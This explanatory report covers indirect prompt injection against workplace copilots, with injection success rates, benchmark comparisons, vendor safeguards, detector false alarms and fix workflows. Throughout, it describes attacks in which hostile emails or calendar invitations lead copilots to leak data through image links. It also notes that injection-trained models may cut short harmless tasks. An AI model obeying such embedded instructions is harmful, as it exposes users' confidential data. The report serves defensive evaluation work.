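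Suppose a tester attacks the furniture company's copilot in ten scenarios, with ten attempts in each. Ten of the 100 attempts succeed, so the success rate per attempt is 10%. The success rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. If all ten successes came in the same scenario, that rate is also 10%, and the vendor has one serious flaw to fix. If every scenario had one success, the rate is 100%, and an attacker who can send ten emails has a fair chance of succeeding whatever the user asks.

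A third measure, success within *k* attempts, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios. When *k* is the full number of attempts made in each scenario, this equals the rate per scenario. For a smaller *k*, the tester can calculate it from the recorded results. If *c* of *n* attempts in a scenario succeeded, *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* include at least one success with probability 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Two successes in 200 attempts give a 1% chance of success within one attempt, 9.8% within ten and 100% within 200.

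When an attacker wants one executive's mailbox and can keep sending emails, what matters most is the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. The rate per attempt matters most when an attacker sends the same email once to each of thousands of strangers. If 10,000 copilots read that email and each has a 0.1% chance of following its instructions, the expected number of leaks is ten, whether or not the attempts are independent.

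Testers also differ in what they count as an attempt. In its browser tests of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic counts only the injections that the model viewed. The equivalent copilot test would count only the hostile emails that the copilot's search retrieves. If the search retrieves the email for half the users, the success rate per email sent is half the rate per email retrieved.

### The 2025 challenge and Gray Swan's benchmarks

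Many of the figures vendors published in 2026 come from two benchmarks built by Gray Swan, each of which grew out of public contests.

The older one is the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the challenge it is based on, held from 8 March to 6 April 2025, in which people attacked agents running on 22 models. Participants could use the chat window or indirect injections. Gray Swan selected attacks submitted to its platform that worked on several models, and it replays them against new models.

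Dziemian and colleagues report on a separate 2025 contest limited to indirect injections. In it, 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, which covered tool use, coding and operating a computer, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Attacks also had to stay hidden from the user, so the test was stricter than one that counts every harmful action and closer to a zero-click attack.

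The newer Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark builds on this contest. Anthropic explains in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report that accompanies a model) that participants attacked leading models in 28 new scenarios. Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across models. The contest's 3.2% isn't a score on the benchmark, because it averages everything people tried, including poor first drafts, whereas the benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked.

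Anthropic stopped reporting ART results because Claude models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases.

### Why repeated attempts don't add up neatly

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, shows how far this can be from the truth. The measured figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reported the model's results on Gray Swan's benchmark:

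| Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The simplest explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Suppose attacks never work in 37% of scenarios and work 7.5% of the time in the other 63%. The average success rate is then 4.7% for one attempt, 34% within ten and 63% within 100, almost exactly as measured. Other mixtures would fit too, and some of the scenarios that survived 100 attempts might break within 1,000. But the success rate must vary between scenarios, because among those that survived the first ten attempts, each further attempt succeeded only about 0.65% of the time on average, compared with 4.7% for the first attempt.

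A low rate per attempt can therefore hide scenarios that an attacker will almost certainly break. In the invented mixture, an attacker who picks a weak scenario and has 100 attempts succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. The vendor needs to know which scenarios are weak, and the average doesn't show that.

The formula can also underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Gray Swan replays attacks from a fixed collection, so a failed attempt does nothing to improve the next one. An attacker who learns from each failure may have a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first.

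### The model alone and the product around it

A test of the model alone measures what the model does after it receives hostile text, while a test of the product also includes whatever the vendor has put around the model. For example, Anthropic runs probes in many of its products, which are small detectors that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

These results are for Claude Opus 4.8 when it reasoned before acting. The browser test allowed 10 attempts per scenario and the other two allowed 200.

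| Setting | Attempts that succeeded, without safeguards | Scenarios broken, without safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Browser | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.5% | 5 of 129 |

In the browser, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 31.5% to 0.5%, and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded fell from 63% to 4%. In coding, safeguards cut successful attempts by about 70% but protected only 8 of the 23 scenarios that the attacker had broken. On the computer tasks, the success rate per attempt fell, but the number of broken scenarios rose by one. Anthropic attributes the rise to a scenario in which no attempt succeeded without safeguards and one in 200 succeeded with them, which could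 easily be chance. With only 14 scenarios, one successful attempt can move the per-scenario rate by seven percentage points.

"With safeguards" can also refer to different protections. When Anthropic later tested Opus 4.8 in the browser with auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, attacks succeeded in 1 of the 129 scenarios instead of 5.

A product can also be weaker than its best model. Claude Fable 5.1 passes a request to the older Opus 4.8 when a classifier detects a possible cybersecurity risk. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports a coding test in which 57% of attack attempts succeeded with the injection probes off. Every success came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A test of Fable 5.1 alone could therefore have shown a 0% attack success rate for a product that failed more than half the time.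 But those 2,826 requests weren't a random sample, because the classifier had already diverted the ones that looked most like hacking. The same problem could arise in any copilot that chooses between several models.

### The 2026 figures

The IPI benchmark allows the most direct comparison between vendors. This table gives the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts:

| Model | Earlier version, 28 scenarios | Enlarged version |
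|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not reported | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Not reported | 9.2% |

The OpenAI figures in the last column come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the others from Anthropic. OpenAI counts 1,810 attacks in the enlarged version and Anthropic 1,804, so the two companies may have used slightly different sets.

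Opus 5's rate more than doubled between the two columns. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks for the second test, which also let the product pass some requests to an older model. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose as well. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is still real, because both figures come from the same version of the test, but the 2.0% figure depends on the test as well as the model.

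Fable 5.1 has the lowest rate in the table. Its rate for a single attempt was 0.1%. Most of the successful attacks were on tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen. The rate within 15 attempts was 4.1% on those tasks, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. The tool use result is encouraging because tool use is the closest of the three to a copilot that reads email through a connector, but the attacks are replays that nobody revised against Fable 5.1.

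The comparison across vendors is rougher. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection-specific safeguards. It tested GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on, and Anthropic says the other companies' models may or may not have had any. These uneven safeguards alone are unlikely to explain the large differences between Fable 5.1 and its rivals, since extra safeguards should have helped the rivals.

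OpenAI also runs its own tests with GPT-Red's attacks. The average success rate of indirect injections fell from 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% against GPT-6 Astra. If each attempt against GPT-6 Astra independently had a 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 3.1% of the time, well below the 8.5% that Gray Swan measured. Gray Swan's attacks are probably harder for this model, which trained against GPT-Red's attacks.

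The two tests rank OpenAI's models in opposite orders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates on OpenAI's indirect tests of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, which makes Luna the safest of the three. On the earlier IPI benchmark, the success rates within 15 attempts were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna, which makes Luna the least safe. A company that used only one of these tests to choose a model for its email assistant could easily choose the wrong one.

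These results go out of date quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. It also warned that the model was more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 in November, as it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

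### What zero successes show

With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presented this as a sign that the problem might be over. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of the same scenarios, so the zero success rate applies to the whole product, not the model alone.

The true success rate can be above zero even if no attack in a sample succeeds. If attacks could succeed in a share *q* of all such scenarios, the chance that they would fail in all 129 randomly chosen ones is (1 − *q*)^129. This chance is 5% when *q* is about 2.3%, which is the usual 95% upper bound. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of scenarios, so to lower it to 0.1%, Anthropic would need about 3,000 scenarios with no successful attack.

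The number of scenarios is a safer basis for this calculation than the number of attempts, because attempts in the same scenario share the same page, task and goal, and so tend to fail together. Using all ten attempts in each of the 129 scenarios would give 3 divided by 1,290, or 0.23%, but that counts the attempts as if they were independent.

The 2.3% bound also holds only if the 129 scenarios are a random sample of the situations that matter and future attackers resemble the ones in the test. Neither is quite true, because Anthropic chose the scenarios, and professional red-teamers had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, two models earlier. Nobody in this test studied Opus 5 with auto mode on and looked for a way past it. The bound doesn't apply to an attacker who does, or to an attack through an unread email in a different product.

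Large public challenges have the same problem. Suppose anyone may email an assistant to try to extract a secret, and all 6,000 attempts fail. The approximation gives an upper bound of 0.05% per attempt, much lower than the bound for 0 of 129, but the challenge tested only one scenario, with one assistant, one secret and one set of tools. Many entrants may also have tried the same few ideas. The result is good evidence that a typical entrant's email will fail against that assistant, but weak evidence about a specialist who works on it for a month or about an assistant with one more way to send data out. Even a very low success rate can leave many working attacks, as the thousands of successes in LLMail-Inject showed.

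Anthropic's earlier 0% attack success rates did not last. According to VentureBeat, every attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a coding test reported in February 2026, with 200 attempts allowed and no safeguards. The attacker was probably too weak for that result to be informative. Anthropic later wrote that the supplied version of Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, could not find successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models. The two companies then trained a stronger version against older Claude models, and it broke Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 coding scenarios.

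### Why a fixed list of attacks flatters a defence

A fixed list contains attacks written before anyone saw the defence. The defence's developer can study the list or train on similar attacks, but the attacks don't change in response. The score therefore shows how well the defence handles known attacks. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke with adaptive attacks had looked nearly perfect in their original tests.

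The human attacks in that study are stronger evidence than you would think from its headline figures. Contestants attacked 10 models and five defences, and their attacks counted only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's. For automated attacks, the agent had to complete only the attacker's task, yet people still broke more of the scenarios. The organisers also paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, so contestants had a reason to keep submitting after they had succeeded. The share of submissions that worked would therefore be a poor measure of how hard the defences were to break.

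A fixed list of attacks also favours models that nobody attacked while the list was being compiled. Gray Swan collects attacks in competitions to break particular models, and those models then tend to score worse because the attacks suit their weaknesses. Anthropic now leaves such models out of its comparisons, which makes them fairer, but the remaining models are all tested with attacks designed for other models.

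The clearest demonstration comes from Anthropic's own coding tests. Gray Swan trained a new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 scenarios as the old one. These are the results for Opus 5 when it reasoned before acting:

| Attacker | Attempts that succeeded, without probes | Scenarios broken, without probes | Attempts that succeeded, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
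|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Shade | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| New Shade | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

The product and the scenarios were the same, and only the attacker had changed. A reader who saw only the first row would have thought Opus 5 with probes was fairly safe.

Anthropic calls the new test "highly permissive" because the attacker trained on the same scenarios it was tested on and had 200 attempts at each. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up and risk detection if they keep trying. That is a fair objection to treating 90.93% as a forecast. The objection is weaker for a widely sold copilot, because an attacker can buy an account, fill it with invented emails and practise there before sending anything to a victim. The attacker still wouldn't know what the victim will ask the copilot or what else is in the mailbox.

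When a test becomes saturated, vendors write a harder one, which makes trends in attack success rates hard to interpret. In late 2025, Anthropic reported a browser attack success rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 without safeguards. The 31.5% reported for Opus 4.8 in 2026 is not evidence of a decline in safety, because Anthropic had replaced its automated test with one that used more complex pages and attacks found by professionals. Opus 4.8's rate on the old test was near zero.

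Live contests avoid some of these problems because people can revise their attacks against the current model. Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a week-long contest with 12 scenarios and Opus 4.8 among the targets. Contestants did not know which model they were attacking. The equivalent contest for Opus 5 was not ready when its system card came out, so the card had no results from people attacking the new model directly.

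### What the vendors disclose

The companies' main published accounts differ in what a reader can check:

| Account | Success rates | Attempts allowed | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's system cards | Per attempt and per scenario, separately for coding, operating a computer and the browser | 10 or 200 per scenario | Results with and without |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card | An average per attempt on OpenAI's own tests; within 1, 10 and 15 attempts on Gray Swan's | Stated for Gray Swan's test | On for Gray Swan's test |
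| Google DeepMind's November 2026 study | Per scenario | Up to 320 per scenario | Off in the main tests |
| Microsoft's red-team findings of June 2026 | None; descriptions such as "high frequency" | Not stated | Complete products, not named |

Anthropic discloses the most, including results that reflect badly on it, such as the 90.93%. Its cards also report mistakes. Gray Swan discovered that tests of some Claude models labelled "without thinking" had allowed the models to reason first. Opus 5's rate on the computer tasks rose from 0.39% to 3.57% with the setting corrected and some requests going to an older model. Readers could see the change because Anthropic had published both the setting and the rate.

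OpenAI's averages are harder to interpret because a 0.21% success rate could mean that a few attacks work occasionally in many scenarios, or that they work often in one. OpenAI has also retired an older test of injections through connectors because recent models had saturated it. That is reasonable for a developer looking for weaknesses, but it removes a published result for the setting closest to a workplace copilot.

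None of these rates is for Microsoft 365 Copilot or Gemini in Workspace. A vendor's customers could learn much more from a figure such as "3 of 60 scenarios broken, with 200 attempts at each". They would also need to know that the hostile text arrived in an unread email, that the safeguards were on, that the attacker could practise against the current product, and which channels the attacker could use to get data out.

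## How do findings turn into filters, policies and training data?

An attack success rate measures how often a copilot fails, but engineers need the individual attacks to fix it. Gavish describes how Google turns such attacks into fixes for Gemini in Workspace. The invented finding below shows the steps.

### From one finding to a test set

Suppose a Google red-teamer plays the buyer at the furniture company, this time with Gemini as her copilot. When she asks for a summary of her week, Gemini follows an instruction in a stranger's calendar invitation and includes an image whose address contains a rival supplier's prices.

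Google's security staff first reproduce the finding, which may take several runs, and then check the catalogue for duplicates. An older entry might describe the same image exit reached from an email, and someone has to decide whether that is one flaw or two. Merging too many entries could hide an untested entry point, but merging too few would fill the catalogue with rewordings of a single attack.

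Next, the staff classify the finding by technique and impact and assign it to owners. It may need more than one, since the engineers who remove links from answers may not be the ones who train Gemini.

A filter built from one attack might block only that exact wording, so Google uses a system called Simula to write synthetic variants. Variants of the invitation attack might change the wording, the language, the user's request or the item that carries the text. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin and colleagues, 2026) describes Simula's main parts, including a taxonomy of what the data should cover and critics that reject poor examples. Gavish credits this workflow with a 75% boost to synthetic data generation, which could mean more data or faster production.

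Google splits the variants into a training set for the defences and a validation set for measuring them. For example, if Simula writes 2,000 variants and Google holds back 400 for validation, Google trains the defences on the other 1,600.

### Measuring the repair

Google simulates complete attacks on Workspace apps such as Gmail and Docs, with and without the new defence, using a standard set of test material. In the invented case, 60 of the 400 held-back variants succeed without the fix and 6 succeed with it, so the attack success rate per variant falls from 15% to 1.5%.

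Both runs should use the same version of the product, because if Google compared today's result with last month's, a new model might account for part of the fall. Chance is unlikely to explain the fall. Treating the variants as independent gives 95% confidence intervals of about 12% to 19% before the fix and 0.7% to 3.2% after it. The real uncertainty is larger because variants of one attack are not independent.

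Engineers can learn more from the six surviving variants than from the percentage. If all six carry their text in an attachment, the fix has a gap that an attacker could use repeatedly. It also matters whether the six were among the original 60, because a variant that works only when the fix is on may have succeeded by chance, or the fix may have opened another route for attacks.

The test also needs harmless material, because a filter that blocked every calendar invitation would bring this attack's success rate close to zero but make the product much less useful.

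### Fast repairs and slow ones

Google's quickest repairs are configuration changes. A central policy engine holds rules about which tools Gemini may call, which tools it may use in sequence and which links it may show. Engineers can change these rules without retraining a model. For the invented finding, they could filter links more strictly so that an answer cannot load an image from an unknown server. If the attack had sent the data out by email, they could stop Gemini from sending a message straight after reading a stranger's invitation, or make it ask the user to confirm.

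The policy engine also allows what Gavish calls "point fixes", such as a pattern that blocks text from a known attack. Attackers can get around a pattern by rewording the text, so these fixes are mostly temporary.

Checks in ordinary code can work where a model's judgement fails. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, while a code check on the model's answers let nothing leak in 15,000 attacks. That test used specific planted secrets, but almost anything in a mailbox may be confidential. A copilot's rules can't detect every secret, so they usually have to restrict where data can go.

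Some of Google's filters are language models that follow written instructions. Engineers revise those instructions and compare the versions on agreed measures of effectiveness. Changing the instructions requires no training, so it should be faster than retraining a classifier, which needs the new variants first and must then do well on the validation set. Gavish says configuration changes are faster than refreshing a model, but gives no times for any of these repairs.

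Training Gemini itself is probably the slowest repair. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google did this for Gemini 2.5. Google generated varied conversations in which the model used tools such as email, and inserted attacks that had already worked. For each attack, it produced a response that ignored the attacker and completed the user's task. It trained Gemini on these examples and then used reinforcement learning, with no noticeable loss of general ability. A hardened model makes attacks less likely to succeed in every feature that uses it, even when a filter misses them, but some can still succeed.

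OpenAI has a similar process for its Atlas browser agent, which it calls a rapid response loop. When its automated attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent on the attacks that currently succeed against it. Engineers also study records of the attacks to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's input and the safeguards around it. OpenAI can also imitate new techniques it sees criminals using and put them through the same loop.

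### Microsoft's equivalents

Microsoft uses a technique called Spotlighting to help a model tell outside text from the user's request. It can put a random marker before and after the outside text, insert a special symbol throughout it, or encode it in a form the model can read. The system prompt tells the model not to follow any instructions in the marked text.

Spotlighting is a probabilistic defence because the model may ignore that rule. On Gemini 2.0, Shi and colleagues tried a version that inserted markers throughout the text. It was only marginally successful, even against attacks not adapted to it. A plain warning placed after the outside text worked much better. They tested Google's version on Google's model, so the results don't show how well Spotlighting works in Copilot.

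Microsoft trained its injection classifier, Prompt Shields, on known techniques in several languages and keeps updating it for new techniques, so a new finding can become training data, much as it can at Google. When the classifier flags something, the application has to block it or take some other defensive action.

Microsoft also tries to block the routes that a whole class of flaws could use to leak data. After the outside researcher Johann Rehberger reported a way to leak data through images, Microsoft blocked that route with a deterministic rule and then blocked related ones, such as certain untrusted links. It is hard to know which flaws belong to such a class. EchoLeak and ReLeak both leaked data through images by using Microsoft's own services, which the existing rules did not cover.

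When Microsoft can't sufficiently detect or limit a harm, it asks for the user's consent. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it. Asking for approval should work best when the user would read the result anyway. Microsoft's red team found human approval easy to defeat when users faced too many requests.

Microsoft warns in its design guidance that these layers can slow the product down, and that engineering, security and product teams have to coordinate to maintain them.

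### Filters and policies for customers

In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a prompt-injection filter for email in Defender for Office 365, its email security product. The filter treats an email containing an injection as high-confidence phishing, and quarantines clear cases before any AI assistant can process them. It is on by default for organisations with Defender for Office 365 Plan 2 or Microsoft 365 E5. The preview began in early July, and on 2 September Microsoft (2026) postponed general release from early September to early October.

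This filter acts at the entry stage, before Copilot's search can retrieve the email. Shared mailboxes are a possible gap. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) notes that Copilot can read any shared mailbox to which the user has delegated access, and recommends licensing Defender for those that receive outside email. If the buyer's company has a shared address for orders, a hostile email sent there could reach her Copilot.

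The Defender filter was already in preview when Cato reported the ReLeak flaws. Cato found that Microsoft's injection protections in Copilot failed, but this doesn't show whether the new filter would have caught the emails.

Customers can also keep outside email away from Copilot, which is close to the blunt rule that Reddy and Gujral proposed after EchoLeak. They do this through Microsoft Purview Data Loss Prevention, a system of rules about how an organisation's data may be used. According to Microsoft, once an administrator turns the rule on, Copilot does not use email from external or untrusted domains in its answers, but the email is still delivered as usual. Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) reports that the rule also covers messages already in the mailbox. It therefore offers some protection against hostile email that has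 already been delivered, whereas the Defender filter checks mail as it arrives.

As with their proposal, Copilot loses useful messages along with dangerous ones. The preview version also treats email from a sister company as external if that company has its own Microsoft 365 tenant. Office 365 IT Pros suggests using administrative units to apply the rule only to likely targets, such as executives. According to Microsoft's general documentation, Copilot rules don't support administrative units, so a company would need to check this first. Microsoft plans a general release in late January 2027.

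Sensitivity labels work at the access stage. A company can label a file "Highly Confidential" and write a rule that stops Copilot from using the contents of anything with that label. An injection then cannot make Copilot leak that text, although the file may still appear among the sources listed with an answer. The rule depends on someone labeling the files correctly, and it doesn't cover calendar invitations, emails sent before 2025 or files stored outside SharePoint Online and OneDrive for Business. A change can take up to four hours to reach Copilot.

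Other data-loss rules scan what the user types for sensitive material, such as credit card numbers. They do little against a zero-click attack, because the user's own request is harmless.

Security staff can see some of the attempts that Copilot stops. *How Microsoft Defender helps security teams detect prompt injection attacks* (Nakibly, 2025) announced alerts and searchable records of injections detected in Copilot, with a reference to the file responsible. For indirect injections, the alerts and records covered malicious SharePoint files. The records contain the classifiers' verdicts, so an attack the classifiers miss will look like ordinary use.

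### What false alarms cost

Suppose a filter scans 10 million harmless messages a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, or 10,000. If 100 real attacks arrive on the same day and the filter catches 90, fewer than one in 100 flagged messages is an attack. Staff who review flagged messages will soon expect the next one to be harmless.

*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) argues that, because of the base-rate problem, a usable detector needs an extremely low false-alarm rate. At a rate of 0.1%, the paper's detector caught 65.3% of the attacks in its benchmark, while the best earlier detector caught 9.4%.

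A false alarm on an email may delay a customer's order, but inside a copilot it can stop a task, because the software withholds a tool result that the model needs. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 detectors on harmless tool results and found false-alarm rates from 0% to over 90%. PIGuard, for example, classified a tool's message confirming a password change as an attack with complete confidence.

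A detector's performance on ordinary text poorly predicted its performance inside an agent. One detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary business emails but 30.1% of harmless tool results in a simulated workplace. It would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks, because a task fails if the detector flags any tool result the task uses.

Engineers can make a detector less sensitive to reduce false alarms, but it then misses more attacks. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) found that at a 1% false-alarm rate, its detectors caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks. The best detector in Liu's study caught 82.2% in the simulated workplace at the same false-alarm rate, so the result depends heavily on the detector and the test. Liu did not test closed commercial detectors.

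Better training data can reduce false alarms. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) added harmless examples matched to the attacks. A standard detector flagged 98% of harmless look-alikes, while one trained with the added examples flagged 11% and still caught nearly all plain-text attacks. Those figures are for applications included in the training data. In new applications, training on look-alikes somewhat reduced the detection of attacks. For the invitation attack, Google would want Simula to write harmless invitations too, including some that ask the buyer to send a price list.

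Training the main model against injections can cause a similar problem. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) warns that a model may learn the typical topics of its security training and then cut short harmless tasks on unfamiliar topics.

### Which findings come first

In August 2023, Microsoft introduced severity rules for AI flaws to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common way to discuss a flaw's impact (Microsoft, 2023). Microsoft says it always prioritises flaws rated Critical or Important. Under the current rules, those ratings cover data theft with or without a click, and the invented finding would be Critical if it concerned Copilot. Microsoft could leave an injection with no security impact until later.

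Severity doesn't determine how long a flaw takes to fix. All three ReLeak attacks fit the description of a Critical flaw, but Microsoft took much longer to fix two of them than the third. CoSnitch, the memory flaw in consumer Copilot, took about eight months to fix, even though UNU gives it a CVSS score of 8.8. A vendor that can't fix a flaw quickly can use a temporary rule while it builds a lasting fix.

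### Does a fix only memorise the reported attack?

A classifier trained on a reported attack might learn only that attack's phrases. Google uses variants and a validation set to guard against this. If the classifier stops most of 400 variants that it never trained on, it has learned more than the wording of one attack. But the same system wrote the training and validation variants, so they may share patterns that a real attacker's text would lack.

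PIGuard shows how misleading such a test can be. It caught only 2.1% of attacks in the simulated workplace, where they arrived inside tool results, yet it appeared to generalise well on the BIPIA benchmark. With false alarms held to 1%, it caught 97.9% of BIPIA's attacks overall and 95.1% of those it had not seen, but its training data had included many other BIPIA examples.

In Liu's tests, detection also seemed to depend more on the kind of document around an attack than on whether the detector had memorised the attack text. PIGuard had trained on 53 of the 62 attacks in another collection, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed the attacks inside tool results, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the results carrying a familiar attack and 55.8% of those carrying an unfamiliar one. The detector that did best in both of Liu's simulated settings had trained on text resembling an agent's tool results,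 and Liu found no overlap between its training data and the tests.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured the same weakness across 18 datasets. The score was the chance that a classifier would rate a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless text. It was 0.997 in an ordinary test, which used held-back examples from the training datasets, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin held back a whole dataset at a time.

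A stricter version of Google's test would keep all examples from some findings or features out of the training data and use them only for testing. For example, engineers could train a filter on attacks that arrive by email and test it on attacks that arrive by calendar invitation. Gavish says that Google tests on held-out examples but does not say whether it separates them this way.

When Shi and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5, they included attacks that misused an email tool and left out those that misused a calendar tool. They then replayed attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 in 1,799 prompts involving five tools absent from the training data. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Some of the improvement may have come from other differences between the models, but training on a fixed list of texts could hardly explain all of it.

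The team then let its automated attackers adapt to Gemini 2.5. The best method succeeded 53.6% of the time in the email scenario and 94.6% in the calendar scenario, so a new attack could still beat the model, especially with a tool that the training had left out. Adding a warning after the outside text cut the calendar rate to 6.2%, which supports using several defences together. Later models resist much better than this 2025 model. But testing on held-out variants doesn't measure how well an attacker will do after studying the fix, so the automated attacker has to search again once the fix is in place.

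### Why old findings run again after each release

A repaired flaw can return when the model changes or when an engineer relaxes a link rule to make a new feature work. Software developers catch such problems through regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after every change. Shi and colleagues include future versions of Gemini in their tests, so Google can find a returning weakness before customers receive the new model.

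If the next release of Gemini raises the success rate of the invitation attack from 1.5% (6 of 400 variants) to 6% (24 of 400), the catalogue entry shows which engineers owned the repair. The standard test material makes it easier to rule out a change in the test as the cause.

Engineers should also repeat the runs without the fix. If the attack success rate stays at 1.5% with the fix but rises from 15% to 40% without it, customers are no worse off yet, but the product depends much more on that one defence. If the rate without the fix instead falls to 1.5%, the fix no longer helps against these variants. When such a fix is a pattern that blocks known attack text, engineers may be able to remove it and avoid the false alarms it causes.

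## Does testing find the paths before attackers do, or must the design change?

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was discovering new attack strategies against its Atlas browser agent "before they show up in the wild". To check such a claim, an outsider would need to know which flaws the vendor's testers found, which ones attackers used, and when each happened. Vendors keep most of their findings private, and careful attackers leave few traces.

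### Who found the known flaws first

OpenAI also provides the best published example supporting the claim. Its automated attacker found a new class of injection, and OpenAI then shipped a retrained model and stronger safeguards. OpenAI has some advantages over criminals because it can see its model's hidden reasoning, knows its own defences and can use a lot of computing power to search for attacks. But its evidence that it found the class before attackers did is weak. It says only that the strategies had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports, and a criminal who had found one would have no reason to report it.

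No one is known to have exploited EchoLeak or ReLeak. Microsoft gave that assurance for EchoLeak. For ReLeak, AIAIAI.FYI attributes it to Cato, while Faisal credits Microsoft in his summary and Cato in his text. The source matters because Microsoft can search Microsoft's servers for signs of an attack and Cato can't.

However, Microsoft was already testing its copilots when outsiders found EchoLeak, and Cato broke the same product again after another year of testing and repairs. Other vendors have had similar trouble. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. One target was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.

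EchoLeak and ReLeak count in favour of testing if it includes the work of outside researchers, who reported the flaws to Microsoft, which fixed them with no known theft in between. They count against the vendor's own testing, because outsiders found the flaws. The lack of known theft may also have been partly luck, since the ReLeak fixes took weeks or months, and any criminal who had found the same flaws could have used them during that time.

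### Why the public record can't settle it

One vendor might find and fix 95 of the 100 flaws in its copilot, while another finds and fixes 5 of 10. If outsiders then find and publish the rest, the public sees five flaws in each product and can't tell that the first vendor's testers caught 95% and the second's caught half.

A vendor could publish enough to distinguish these cases without describing a single flaw. Suppose its staff found 60 flaws in a year and outsiders reported 20, of which 15 were already in the vendor's catalogue. The staff had therefore found 75% of the flaws that outsiders came across. If that share holds for all flaws, the 60 are 75% of the total, which makes the total 80. Staff and outsiders together know of 65, so about 15 remain for someone else to find. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations:

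total ≈ (found by staff × found by outsiders) / found by both = (60 × 20) / 15 = 80

The estimate assumes that outsiders are as likely to find a flaw the staff missed as one the staff found. In practice both groups probably find the easy flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Google checks new findings against its catalogue for duplicates, so it should have the numbers needed for this estimate, but Gavish does not give them.

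Evidence of real attacks is also incomplete, because the victim of a zero-click attack may never notice it. A vendor that learns of a flaw can search old records for signs of exploitation, but only if it kept the right records for long enough. An assurance that nobody exploited a flaw is therefore more credible if the vendor says which records it searched and how far back.

David C advises organisations to log enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and its tool calls. He expects attackers to need several tries, so failed calls could reveal an attack early. Watching for failed calls would work less well against an attacker who had practised on their own account.

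### Injections on the web and in email

Threat researchers have found many attempted injections, mostly on public web pages, where they are easiest to look for. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, a web archive that adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month. Google searched for phrases common in known injections, used Gemini to classify the intent of each match, and had people review the results.

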